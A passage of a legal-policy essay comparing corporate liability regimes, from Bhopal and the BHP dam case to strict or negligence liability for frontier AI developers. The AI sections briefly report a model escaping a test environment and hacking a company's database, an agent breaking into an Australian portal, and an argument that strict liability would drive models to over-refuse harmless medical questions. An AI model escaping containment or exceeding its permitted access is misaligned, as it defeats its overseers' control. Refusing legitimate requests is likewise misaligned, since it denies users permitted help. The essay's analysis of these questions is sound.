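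Dow's purchase of UCC in 2001 added another corporate veil. Dow bought the shares, so UCC still exists and still owes whatever it owed before. *Public Interest Litigation in the Madhya Pradesh High Court*, a campaign group's page adapted from an Amnesty International report, states that Dow asked the court to remove it from a 2004 suit over the pollution, arguing that it was a separate company. The same campaign's *Corporate Veil Between Dow Chemical and Union Carbide* states that 98% of UCC's sales now go to Dow.

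That figure does not show that UCC is a sham, and UCC's reported sales of $6.9 billion in 2014 mean it is not an empty shell. But when a subsidiary sells almost everything to its owner, the owner can influence how much profit stays in the subsidiary by setting the price. Frontline's *Veil of deception* argues that the law of the US state of Delaware applies, and that claimants could reach Dow under it by showing fraud or a similar wrong. No court has accepted this argument for Bhopal, and Dow is still contesting Indian jurisdiction.

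### Parent companies in the English courts

Victims of British multinationals have had more success by arguing that the parent broke its own duty of care. In *Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019), some 1,800 Zambian villagers sued a copper mine's owner and the owner's London-based parent, Vedanta, alleging that the mine had polluted their water. The UK Supreme Court held that ordinary negligence law applies to parent companies. Owning a subsidiary gives a parent the opportunity to control it. Whether the parent owes a duty to outsiders depends on how far it used that opportunity to take over, control, supervise or advise on the activity that caused the harm. A parent can also owe a duty because it publicly claimed to supervise the subsidiary, even if it did not.

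*Okpabi v. Shell* (2021) concerned more than 40,000 Nigerians who blamed a Shell subsidiary's pipelines for oil spills. The Supreme Court rejected the lower court's view that a parent could not acquire a duty just by issuing safety policies for the whole group. It discussed four ways a duty might arise: the parent manages or jointly manages the activity, gives defective safety advice or policies that the subsidiary follows, takes steps to make the subsidiary comply with its policies, or claims publicly to supervise it. It also warned judges against deciding such cases before the company has disclosed its internal documents, which are likely to show who made the decisions.

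Both rulings decided only that the villagers had an arguable case. Vedanta settled in 2021 without admitting liability, and the Shell case was listed for trial in 2027.

The first full trial involved BHP, the Anglo-Australian mining group. On 5 November 2015 the Fundão dam near Mariana in Brazil collapsed, killing 19 people and sending more than 40 million cubic metres of mining waste down the Doce River to the Atlantic. The dam belonged to Samarco, a company that BHP's Brazilian subsidiary and the mining company Vale owned in equal shares. In *Município De Mariana v BHP Group (UK) Ltd*, more than 600,000 claimants sued BHP's British and Australian parent companies in London. The trial judge, O'Farrell (2025), found both companies liable on 14 November 2025.

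O'Farrell accepted two grounds for holding BHP liable and rejected a third, that BHP had abused its power as a controlling shareholder. Brazilian environmental law makes a "polluter" pay without proof of fault, and the term covers those indirectly responsible for the pollution. BHP counted as a polluter because, together with Vale, it was Samarco's controlling shareholder and directing mind, according to Linklaters' *English High Court rules in claimants' favour in Brazilian dam liability judgment*. She also found BHP negligent. According to Cornerstone Barristers' *High Court rules that BHP is liable for the collapse*, BHP knew or should have known of serious structural problems by August 2014, and it was not reasonable to keep raising the dam after that.

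Sidley's *English High Court Finds BHP Liable in Landmark £36 Billion Fundão Dam* (2025) calls the BHP case the first in which a court has found a UK-based parent liable for the actions of an overseas subsidiary. Both sides agreed that Brazilian law governed liability, so the judgment does not state English law, as Linklaters' *English court finds BHP liable for Brazilian dam collapse* notes. This limits its value as a precedent. The same claim would have depended on negligence alone under a law without a broad definition of "polluter".

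The victims are also still waiting, eleven years after the collapse. BHP said it would appeal, and the trial on damages had yet to take place in October 2026. *Fight for control of Mariana Dam litigation heads to Court of Appeal* (Rose, 2026) reports that the court agreed in November to hear a dispute over which law firm should represent the claimants.

UCC's position would have differed under each approach:

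| Approach | What makes the parent liable | UCC's likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Seth, 1988 | Real control, whether or not the parent used it | Liable, on the evidence he had |
| *Vedanta* and *Okpabi* | The parent's own part in the dangerous activity, or a public claim to supervise it | A case strong enough for trial; the result would depend on the design, the audits and the 1984 survey |
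| Brazilian environmental law in the BHP case | Direct or indirect responsibility for the polluting activity, including through control | Probably liable, since UCC had a majority of UCIL and BHP had only half of Samarco |

### A developer that serves its own model

A frontier AI developer usually trains its model, decides on its safeguards and runs it for users over the internet. If the model hurts someone in India, the victim can sue the company that made those decisions without having to pierce the corporate veil. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, for example, blame OpenAI's staff in California for not calling the police.

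Developers have foreign subsidiaries, but these often handle sales, contracts or local compliance. Suing one of them alone would be worse than suing UCIL alone, because UCIL ran the plant. A subsidiary may mainly help victims by establishing jurisdiction or providing some local assets to seize. This could change if developers moved their riskiest work into thinly funded subsidiaries, and the arguments about UCC would then apply directly.

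### Developers, cloud hosts, customers and users

Many people use a model through another company's product. In the earlier example, where a model recommends a fatal dose at a Mumbai hospital, a Bangalore start-up might have built the hospital's medical assistant on the Californian developer's model and run it on an American cloud company's computers. The developer can say the start-up ignored its warnings about medical use. The start-up can blame the model, the cloud company can say it only rented out computers, and all of them can say the doctor should have checked the dose.

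These companies are not parent and subsidiary, so piercing the veil would not help. The family has to show what each company did wrong, and the *Vedanta* approach is a useful guide because it rests on ordinary negligence. A developer that reviews the start-up's product, or promises to monitor for dangerous uses, has a stronger duty than one that only sells access. A cloud company that only supplies computing power has a weak duty. As with UCC, this creates a risk that developers will check and promise less.

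Downloaded models are the hardest case. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can run a copy and remove its safeguards. The developer can then say that it no longer controls the model. A court that looked only at control on the day of the harm would let the developer off because it had made the model impossible to recall. Seth's answer to UCC applies here, because the developer chose to give up control. A negligence claim would therefore focus on the decision to publish and what the developer knew about the risks at the time. The claimant would still have to overcome the argument that the criminal who used the model was the real cause.

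Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, but they can still blame one another. In California negligence cases, each defendant at fault can owe all of the victim's economic losses, such as medical bills and lost earnings, but only its own percentage of non-economic losses, such as grief and pain. If a family has $1 million in economic losses and $4 million in non-economic losses, and the jury puts 20% of the blame on the developer and 80% on a criminal with no money, the developer pays $1.8 million of the $5 million.

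The European Union has gone further to ensure that victims have a company to sue. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective product can sue its maker and the maker of a defective component, such as an AI model. If the maker is outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer or the maker's authorised representative. Where several companies are liable, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it will not cover some downloadable models.

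### Contracts that pass the bill along

Companies in the chain also divide the cost by contract. A developer's standard terms commonly limit what a business customer can recover from it to roughly a year's fees, and require the customer to indemnify the developer (repay its losses) if outsiders sue over the customer's product. Meta supplies its downloadable Llama 3 models "as is", under a licence that requires users to indemnify Meta against outsiders' claims over their use of the models.

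The Mumbai patient signed none of these contracts, so they do not stop the family from suing the developer, but they affect who bears the cost afterwards. Suppose the family wins $3 million. If the developer pays, it can claim the whole sum from the start-up under the indemnity. If the start-up pays and had spent $200,000 on the model in the past year, the limit on the developer's liability leaves the start-up with at least $2.8 million to pay.

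An indemnity is worth only what the other company can pay. If the start-up has $5 million and its product causes $500 million of harm, the developer can recover at most 1% of the loss. Such contracts do little to protect a developer against a catastrophe unless its customer is very rich or well insured. They work much better for smaller accidents, when they can shift the whole cost to a start-up that cannot retrain the model.

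## Fault, strict liability and absolute liability

Once victims have brought the right company before a court, they have to show that it is liable. Under strict liability, they don't have to prove carelessness, but the company still has some defences. India's rule of absolute liability removes those defences.

### Negligence and *Rylands v. Fletcher*

A victim who claims negligence must prove that the company owed her a duty to take reasonable care, that it failed to do so, and that this failure caused her injury. Causation is often the hardest of these to prove. At Bhopal, the victims would have had to show both that the refrigeration was off and that running it would have prevented the leak or made it smaller.

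The classic form of strict liability comes from *Rylands v. Fletcher*, a case about a flooded coal mine. John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found old mine shafts under the site but failed to seal them, and in 1860 the water burst through into Thomas Fletcher's mine. Rylands himself had not been careless, but an English court held him liable in 1866, and the House of Lords agreed two years later. Under the rule from the case, anyone who brings onto his land something likely to do damage if it escapes must pay for the damage if it does escape.

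Later judges limited the rule to cases where the use of land is "non-natural" and the dangerous thing escapes from the land. In *Read v. Lyons* (1947), an inspector injured by an explosion inside a munitions factory lost her case because nothing had escaped. The Supreme Court of India's *M.C. Mehta and Anr. vs. Union of India & Ors* (1986) also lists five defences: an act of God, the act of a stranger, the victim's own fault, the victim's consent and, in some cases, permission under a statute. In *Rickards v. Lothian* (1913), for example, a landlord did not have to pay for a tenant's ruined stock because an unknown person had caused the flood by blocking a washbasin upstairs and leaving the tap running.

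### The rule of December 1986

The Delhi judges decided that a rule from 1866 could not guide a modern industrial economy, and they had to replace it quickly. Chief Justice Bhagwati, who was about to retire, wrote that they had four days to produce a judgment after the hearing ended on 15 December 1986.

In the Oleum gas case, the Supreme Court of India held that a company engaged in a "hazardous or inherently dangerous" activity must compensate everyone harmed by an accident in that activity. The company is liable even if it took all reasonable care, and none of the *Rylands* defences applies. The duty extends to people working inside the factory, so the inspector in *Read v. Lyons* would have won under this rule. The duty is also "nondelegable", so a company cannot escape it by hiring a contractor.

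The Court gave two reasons. First, the company runs the dangerous activity for profit, so the law should presume that it may operate only on condition that it pays for accidents as one of its overheads. Second, only the company has the resources to discover the hazards, guard against them and warn people. The second reason is close to Shavell's argument that liability works well when the company knows more than the government about the risk.

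The judgment left much undecided. The applicants had argued that Shriram, although a private company, had to respect the constitutional right to life because the state supported and regulated its business. The judges said they had not had time to decide this. They also gave no test for what counts as hazardous.

Because the Court had not decided the constitutional point, it declined to set up its own process for the claims and ordered no payment. It told Delhi's legal aid board to sue Shriram on behalf of the injured within two months, at the city administration's expense, and asked the High Court to assign judges to hear the suits quickly. In February the Court had made Shriram deposit Rs 20 lakh (two million rupees) as security. The main law reports contain no award from those suits.

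### A saboteur under the three rules

UCC says a worker at Bhopal deliberately ran water into the tank. If we assume that this is true, and that the refrigeration, scrubber and flare tower were out of use at the time, the case is a good test of the three liability standards.

In a negligence case, UCC would argue that the worker's crime, not its own conduct, caused the deaths. The victims would reply that safety equipment is meant to contain a runaway reaction however it starts. They would probably win if they could prove that working equipment would have saved lives, but proving this would take years and require engineers and plant records. If all the equipment had been running and the gas had still escaped, the victims would lose.

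Under *Rylands*, the victims would need to prove only that the gas escaped and hurt them. UCC could then plead the act of a stranger as a defence. English courts ask whether the defendant controlled the person and whether it should have expected and guarded against what he did. An employee is harder to classify as a stranger than a trespasser is. The court would therefore still have to examine UCC's precautions.

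Under absolute liability, UCC would have to compensate the victims regardless of who let the water in. UCC might have argued that sabotage is not an "accident", the word the Court used, but that reading would restore the defence the Court had just removed.

| | Negligence | *Rylands* | Absolute liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| What victims must prove | Carelessness that caused their injuries | The gas escaped from the company's land and injured them | An accident in a hazardous activity injured them |
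| Sabotage, safety equipment off | Company probably pays | Company probably pays | Company pays |
| Sabotage, everything working | Company does not pay | Depends on whether the worker counts as a stranger | Company pays |

The stranger defence weakens deterrence more when strangers cause a larger share of disasters. In the earlier example of a $10 billion disaster and a $20 million precaution, suppose the company pays nothing when a stranger is to blame, and the precaution works equally well against all causes. The company will skip the precaution if strangers cause more than 60% of disasters, because its expected bill per disaster is then below the $4 billion needed to justify the expense. Few chemical leaks are sabotage, so the defence makes little difference at a pesticide plant, but it could matter much more for AI, where criminals might cause most of the worst harm.

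### Doubts about the rule, 1989–1996

For several years it was unclear whether the Delhi rule was law. A judgment binds later courts only on points the judges needed to decide, and anything else is obiter, a remark in passing. The Delhi judges had ordered nobody to pay, so they may not have needed to decide the rule.

In its Bhopal rulings of 1989 to 1991, the Supreme Court declined to measure the settlement with UCC against the absolute liability rule from the Oleum gas case. Two judges who had sat on the Oleum gas bench later took different views of the rule. Justice K. N. Singh endorsed it in a separate opinion in December 1989, but Ranganath Misra, by then Chief Justice, called it "essentially obiter" in October 1991.

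In 1996 two judges settled the matter in *Indian Council for Enviro-Legal Action v. Union of India*, a case about chemical companies that had dumped toxic sludge at Bichhri, a village in Rajasthan, and poisoned the local wells. The judges held that the Delhi rule was binding and suited India better than the English or Australian alternatives. They had good reason to reject Misra's view, because the Delhi bench had sent the victims to the lower courts, and those courts needed to know what the victims had to prove.

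The companies at Bichhri resisted payment for another fifteen years. In 2011 the Court ordered them to pay about Rs 37 crore for the clean-up, with compound interest at 12% from 1997. The interest had by then multiplied the debt nearly fivefold, and interest at that rate removes most of the advantage of delaying payment.

The Court has also rejected a defence similar to sabotage. In *M.P. Electricity Board v. Shail Kumari* (2002), a live wire on a flooded road electrocuted a man cycling home. The board said a thief had diverted the current, but the Court held that the theft was no defence and made the board pay. Since 2010, a statute has required the National Green Tribunal, India's environmental court, to decide accident cases without regard to fault.

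### The Visakhapatnam leak

On 7 May 2020 styrene vapour leaked from a plastics plant at Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast, killing twelve people and sending hundreds to hospital. The plant belonged to LG Polymers India, a subsidiary of South Korea's LG Chem. The tank had stood idle during the Covid-19 lockdown. Styrene can react with itself and heat up, and a state committee blamed the management for monitoring the temperature poorly, running short of the chemical that slows the reaction, and refrigerating the tank for only part of the day.

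The National Green Tribunal took up the case the next day without waiting for anyone to sue. It ordered LG Polymers to deposit Rs 50 crore (about $6.6 million), a sum it based partly on the company's financial worth. On 1 June it held the company absolutely liable and assigned the money to the victims and the clean-up as a first instalment. The Bhopal victims had waited three years for an interim order, and UCC never paid the money.

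The final amount has taken much longer to settle. LG Polymers appealed, arguing among other things that the tribunal could not start a case on its own initiative. The Supreme Court upheld that power in October 2021, in a case about waste management in Mumbai. In July 2024, while the Indian court cases were still pending, LG Chem promised about 20 billion won (roughly Rs 120 crore) to support local people, more than twice the deposit, although no court had ordered it to.

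Absolute liability therefore quickly settled whether the company had to pay, as it was meant to, but left the amount unresolved for years. LG Polymers' working business in India also helped, because it gave the company a reason to obey the tribunal. It is harder to tell whether the rule made anyone more careful. Managers had known about it for decades and still let the tank get warm, but a single accident is not evidence of how many others the rule prevented.

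### Is frontier AI development abnormally dangerous?

American courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite. Under the current Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, an activity qualifies if it is uncommon and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who specialises in AI governance, argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts should treat frontier AI in the same way. He points out that safety is an unsolved technical problem, so a developer can follow industry best practices and still release something dangerous. In his example, OpenAI runs all the standard tests on a model, but a criminal then gets round its safeguards to run a huge internet scam. Under negligence, OpenAI would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew the safeguards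 were likely to fail.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Ramakrishnan and van der Merwe give a qualified defence of negligence. They note that it is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, since no state's courts have clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service.

Weil's case depends on three premises.

*A serious risk remains even with reasonable care.* This is the strongest of the three, and Ramakrishnan's own article contains some of the best evidence for it. He cites an OpenAI model that escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and hacked another company's database, and OpenAI's finding in June that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

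*The activity is uncommon.* Only a few companies train frontier models now. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many developers, and the Restatement does not treat an activity in common use as abnormally dangerous. But much depends on which activity the court considers. Using a chatbot is already common, while training a frontier model may remain rare for years. It would also be odd for developers to gain a defence because more of them took up a dangerous activity.

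*The danger lies in the activity itself.* Courts have generally refused to apply this kind of strict liability to companies that sell dangerous things rather than use them. Gun makers have avoided it because judges reason that the danger comes from misuse. Weil answers that nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, whereas AI developers can build safeguards that block harmful uses. That is a good reason to hold developers responsible for weak safeguards, but negligence law can already do that.

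A model that breaks into a computer system without being instructed to is more like dynamite, which can cause harm even when handled carefully, than like a gun, which usually causes harm because someone misuses it. A court could therefore accept Weil's argument for strict liability when a model acts this way and reject it when a criminal uses the model to do harm. An Indian court would have a similar choice under absolute liability. When the Supreme Court of India created that rule, it had in mind a factory that endangers its workers and neighbours, but the people a model harms need not be anywhere near its developer.

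### The model bill

Legislators can avoid these disputes by declaring the activity dangerous. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a bill for this purpose in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*.

The bill makes frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm from their models, and victims need not prove a defect. Harm is catastrophic if, in one event or over twelve months, it includes at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, at least $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. If several frontier developers contributed to the model, a victim can recover full damages from any of them. Startups, cloud companies and users are exempt, and contracts that make them indemnify the developer are void. A developer could not argue in its defense that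 the model acted on its own.

Bhopal would easily have met these thresholds, but the Delhi leak would not have. Whether Visakhapatnam met them would have depended on how many injuries counted as serious. The bill is aimed at disasters that have not happened yet. Among the AI cases, the Tumbler Ridge shooting and the break-in at the Australian portal would both fall short, so those plaintiffs would still need another basis for their claims.

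It covers only general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That gives companies a clear threshold, but developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computation, so dangerous models can fall below it. American courts also presume that a statute applies only domestically unless lawmakers say otherwise. A legislature that wanted to protect people in Bhopal or Tumbler Ridge would have to state that the law applies abroad.

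### Harmless uses

Most uses of a model are harmless or useful, and Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it would suppress some of them. Under strict liability, a developer pays for all the harm its model does but collects only part of the benefit. For example, a model might answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses an answer for self-harm, it will make the model refuse far too often.

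Suppose a feature earns the developer $50 million a year, gives the public another $500 million in benefits that nobody pays for, and does $100 million of harm. Under strict liability the developer drops it, and society is $450 million a year worse off. Under negligence a court can weigh the benefits and find that offering the feature was reasonable.

Weil and Shavell would keep strict liability and have the government subsidise the benefits. In this example, $50 million a year would let the developer break even. Ramakrishnan replies that the subsidy would have to be tied to this particular feature, because a developer paid simply for making AI would take the money and still drop the feature. No government is likely to know enough to subsidise thousands of separate behaviours.

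This objection is strong against strict liability for everyday accidents, but weaker against the model bill, which applies only to catastrophes. A medicine chatbot could cause 100 deaths across many users in a year, but that is not the typical case. The difficulty is greater with tools that find flaws in software, because attackers and defenders want the same thing from them.

The objection also bears on the Delhi Court's first reason. Making a company pay for accidents out of its profits works well if those profits roughly reflect the product's value to people. Farmers pay for pesticide, but many people use chatbots for free, so a chatbot company's profits may understate the product's value.

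### Crimes by users

In many of the scenarios that worry people, a criminal uses the model to do the harm. The developer may still be liable in negligence if it should have foreseen the crime and guarded against it, but judges often limit such claims. Some people in the AI industry think that developers should never be liable for misuse, a view Ramakrishnan calls "indefensible".

He finds liability for all misuse just as implausible. If a model taught a beginner enough programming to break into a crypto wallet, few people would want the developer to pay merely because the model taught well.

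A narrower rule might apply only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, but Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could define them. A model that can attack a power grid by itself would surely qualify. It is less clear whether a model that finds flaws in complicated code would, or one that finds flaws in simple code. To draw the line, a judge would have to compare risks and benefits, which negligence already requires.

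The model bill mostly avoids this problem by using the amount of harm that occurred as its test, instead of what the AI model could do. For AI models whose weights anyone can download, it makes the developer liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophes for five years after release, including those involving modified copies. Parties could therefore still dispute, to some extent, what the developer should have expected, but victims would not have to show that the developer was careless.

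Neither strict liability nor negligence helps if nobody knows which model the criminal used. A developer that runs its own model usually has logs, but there may be none for a downloaded copy. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability could therefore push developers towards publishing weights, because it raises the cost of being traced. Under negligence, a developer that chose the riskier kind of release without a good reason would at least risk a jury finding that choice careless.

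### The decision to release

Weil's best argument against negligence is that courts applying it judge how carefully someone did something, but not whether they should have done it at all. If he hits someone with his SUV, a court will ask whether he was speeding or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk. He expects courts to treat AI the same way, examining a developer's tests and filters but not its decision to release the model. If nobody knows how to make a model safe, that decision matters more than any filter.

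Ramakrishnan replies that courts do ask this question. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. When the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sued OpenAI, the company said it had tested the model thoroughly.

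He seems to be right about the law, but victims would still find such a case hard to win. They would have to show what the developer knew about the risk when it released the model, and most of that evidence is in the developer's files. The developer would also argue that its competitors were releasing similar models. That argument would probably influence a jury, though it is not a complete defence. American courts have accepted since *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats without radios, that a whole industry can be careless.

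Ramakrishnan would make these cases easier to bring. If a model clearly malfunctions, for example by urging a user to kill himself, he would let a jury infer, without further evidence, that the developer was careless. He would also extend the duty of care to some financial and emotional injuries that negligence law does not now cover. With these changes, the two sides would differ mainly over harm that a developer could not reasonably have prevented except by not releasing the model.

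When the possible harm exceeds everything the developer owns, negligence also has the advantage Shavell identified, because taking care can save the company from bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan adds that under negligence, a company's lawyers can tell its executives that better testing will protect the company in court, an argument that is much weaker if the company must pay regardless.

Both rules can discourage a company from looking for hazards, a flaw the Delhi judges overlooked. Their second reason was that the company alone can discover the hazards, but a company that looks for them also creates evidence against itself. That evidence can help victims prove what caused their injuries, and it can expose the company to punitive damages if it shows that the company knew of the danger. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability makes this worse in one respect, because a careful investigation no longer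 helps defend the company. He concludes that liability needs safety regulation alongside it.

### The European Union's rule

The EU's new Product Liability Directive takes a middle course. The 1985 directive still governs products that companies put on the market before 9 December 2026.

A victim must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, but not that the company was careless. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, where the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. These rules address much of the problem of evidence being held in a developer's files.

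A victim can still sue a maker outside the EU, as well as its importer or authorised representative. If there is neither, she can sue a company that stores and ships the product, though this option hardly matters for software. A distributor or, in some cases, an online marketplace becomes liable if it fails to name one of these companies within a month. A French user injured by a Californian model might therefore sue an Irish subsidiary that supplies it in Europe, though the subsidiary's assets might be small, as UCIL's were.

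The directive also makes the company liable to the victim for the full amount when a defect and a third party's act, such as sabotage, together caused the injury. But the company can escape liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, a defence that absolute liability would not allow. Member states can remove this defence. Where they keep it, developers will probably rely on it when a model behaves in a way nobody anticipated.

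Only individuals can claim under the directive. They can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used solely for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work at all. The Australian government could not have used such a law after the break-in at its portal. The directive also covers only products that a company has put on the market or into service, and OpenAI was testing the agent internally. Ramakrishnan makes the same criticism of American product liability, which would miss many internal tests and stolen models, both of which negligence covers.

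### The Senate proposals

In September 2026 American senators began negotiating a federal "duty of care" for AI developers. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that the duty would make companies responsible for designing safe products and give federal courts a role. Reuters reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. This resembles negligence, but the government would check for carelessness before anyone is hurt, and its enforcement of the duty would not by itself compensate victims.

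According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws. Negligence is mostly state law, so if the override extended to it, the Tumbler Ridge families could lose the claims they are relying on.

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wanted companies to face lawsuits as well. He chaired a hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September and called for new regulation, which put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). By the next day, he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions,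 lawmakers say* (2026). Such a law could settle who is liable when an agent gains access that no human intended, a question raised by the Australian break-in. In the House, a Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

As of 7 December 2026, there were no reports that either chamber had passed any of these proposals. For now, someone injured by an American developer's model would usually have to rely on state law and prove that the developer was careless.

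## Damages scaled to the size of the enterprise

Absolute liability determines whether a hazardous company must pay. At the end of the Oleum gas judgment, the Supreme Court of India also addressed how much it must pay, holding that compensation must be "correlated to the magnitude and capacity of the enterprise" so that it has a deterrent effect. The larger and more prosperous the company, the more it must pay for the harm from an accident.

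The judges in the Oleum gas case spent two sentences on scaling damages to the size of the enterprise. They gave no formula and did not say whether size meant assets, sales or profits. Indian judges have disagreed about the idea since. In *Deepak Nitrite v. State of Gujarat* (2004), a lower court had ordered companies on a polluted industrial estate to pay 1% of their annual sales. The Supreme Court said the payment must bear some relation to the harm as well as to the company's size, and sent the case back for findings on the damage. In *Benzo Chem* (2024), it cancelled a Rs 25 crore penalty that the National Green Tribunal had based on a company's revenue, because revenue had no connection with the damage. In *Rhythm County* (January 2026), two other judges accepted that the scale of a business could be a relevant factor.

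### The argument for scaling

The Delhi Court's reasoning can be set out in three steps:

1. Damages should deter companies from taking too little care.
2. A sum that would deter a small company will not deter a large one.
3. Damages should therefore rise with the size of the company.

In the deterrence model, a company compares the cost of a precaution with the damages it would avoid, so its size matters only if it is too poor to pay them. A $20 million precaution that saves an expected $50 million a year leaves the company $30 million better off, whether it is worth $20 billion or $2 trillion. Most people would nonetheless accept without much thought that larger companies need larger damages to deter them, since a $100 parking fine worries a student more than a millionaire.

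The parking fine differs from damages against a company because an extra $100 matters less to a millionaire than to a student. The millionaire may also park illegally for convenience, which he does not weigh in dollars. A company mostly tries to make money, and its shareholders can spread their risks over many companies.

In *Should Defendants' Wealth Matter?*, Arlen (1992) showed that the intuition holds if people care less about each dollar as they get richer. Spending on care then reduces a rich person's welfare less, so the rich should take more care, and higher damages would make them do so. She still advised against basing damages on wealth, because it would discourage people from building up wealth and would be expensive to administer. In a later survey, *Tort Damages*, Arlen (1998) says wealth is irrelevant if people value every dollar equally, which may describe many corporations.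 She also reports a reply by the economists Thomas Miceli and Kathleen Segerson, who found that under strict liability damages should not depend on wealth even when the people paying them are risk averse. Their result applies to the Delhi rule, which is a form of strict liability.

In *Punitive Damages and the Rule of Law*, Abraham and Jeffries add a legal objection. They argue that evidence of wealth encourages jurors to punish a company for what it is, and to assume without proof that a big company caught once must have done the same thing many times. Abraham and Jeffries would keep the evidence out of court. Polinsky and Shavell likewise see a conflict between deterrence and the law's attention to wealth.

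A large company may even need less legal pressure to invest in safety. Trout reports that when safety research is a fixed cost paid in advance, companies with less output have less reason to pay for it. The same research can protect one plant or fifty, so the owner of fifty gets more benefit from the same spending.

### Two companies with the same plant

Suppose two companies each run a plant that could do $1 billion of harm. One company has a capacity of $2 billion and the other $200 billion, and a court sets damages at 5% of capacity. Each plant has a 1% chance of an accident in a given year, and a precaution would halve that chance. At each plant, the precaution would prevent $5 million of expected harm a year, so it is worth buying for up to that amount a year.

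| | Small company | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | $2 billion | $200 billion |
| Damages at 5% | $100 million | $10 billion |
| Damages compared with the harm | One tenth | Ten times |
| Most it would spend on the precaution each year, if certain to pay | $0.5 million | $50 million |

The large company's $10 billion bill is the right size only if the company expects to pay one time in ten, because its expected payment per accident then equals the $1 billion of harm. If payment is more likely, the company will spend too much on precautions or close a plant that was worth running. The small company will take too little care even if it is certain to pay, because the rule charges it only $100 million when it could have afforded the full $1 billion.

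On a more charitable reading, the judgment doesn't give the small company a discount. The Court separately required the enterprise to compensate everyone affected, so scaling could be a supplement that only large companies pay. The small company would then owe $1 billion and take the right amount of care, but the large company's extra $9 billion would still need a justification.

Scaling also counts size twice, because bigger companies usually have more plants and so more accidents. A company with ten of these plants and a capacity of $20 billion has a 10% chance of an accident each year and owes $1 billion when one happens. Its expected bill is $100 million a year, a hundred times the single-plant company's $1 million, though it is only ten times as likely to have an accident.

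The company with ten plants could cut its expected damages to $10 million by putting each plant in a separate subsidiary, if courts measured each subsidiary alone. At Bhopal, 5% of UCIL's Indian assets would have been about Rs 5 crore, so the Delhi rule also needs a rule about parent companies.

### When size is a fair stand-in

An enterprise's size can help a court set damages when nobody can measure the harm. If a model gives slightly bad medical advice to millions of people, a court may never find out how many it hurt, but a developer with ten times the sales has probably reached more people. Size is less useful for a chemical plant. The harm at Bhopal depended on how much gas was in the tank and how many people lived downwind, and UCC's worldwide sales were no guide to either.

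Courts also undervalue some harms that they can count. Arlen's survey notes that awards for deaths rarely exceed the $3 million to $6 million at which researchers then valued a life, based on what people would accept for running a small risk of death. A supplement would push these awards in the right direction, but valuing the deaths properly would be more accurate, because a supplement makes the award for the same death larger when a richer company causes it.

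A low chance of having to pay is a better reason for higher damages than the size of the enterprise. A multinational may escape liability more often than a local firm because it can afford better lawyers and get cases moved abroad. Courts can correct for this by dividing the harm by the chance of payment, and size is only a rough guide to that chance. Calandrillo (2012) argues that courts should award punitive damages whenever a defendant has escaped liability before, even by luck and without malice, though American law normally requires worse conduct.

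Arlen describes a version that also rewards companies for policing themselves. Suppose half of all accidents come to light if a company monitors its operations and reports what it finds, and a tenth if it does not. For $1 billion of harm, a company would pay $2 billion if it had monitored and reported properly and $10 billion if it had not, regardless of its wealth.

The hardest case for the economists is a company whose managers ignore small sums. They reply that a large company can delegate. A supermarket chain's board does not inspect wet floors, but it can pay somebody in each shop to do so. This reply is weaker for decisions that only senior managers can take, such as storing methyl isocyanate in bulk or releasing a model before its tests are finished. If the board of the $200 billion company looks only at risks that could cost it 1% of its value, it will not consider a $1 billion liability.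 A larger award would make the board consider the risk, but so would a law requiring a named director to sign off on the decision.

### Fines based on turnover

European regulators already scale penalties to company size. Under the EU's data protection law, a fine can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limit for breaches of competition law is 10% of turnover. The EU's AI Act caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at €15 million or 3%, again whichever is higher. Within these limits, regulators set fines according to how serious the breach was. Meta's €1.2 billion data protection fine in 2023 was about 1% of its revenue.

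English judges come closer to the Delhi rule when they sentence companies for safety crimes. Their guideline sets the starting point for a fine according to the company's turnover. For the gravest offences, it is £250,000 for a company with turnover of up to £2 million, and £4 million for one with turnover of £50 million or more.

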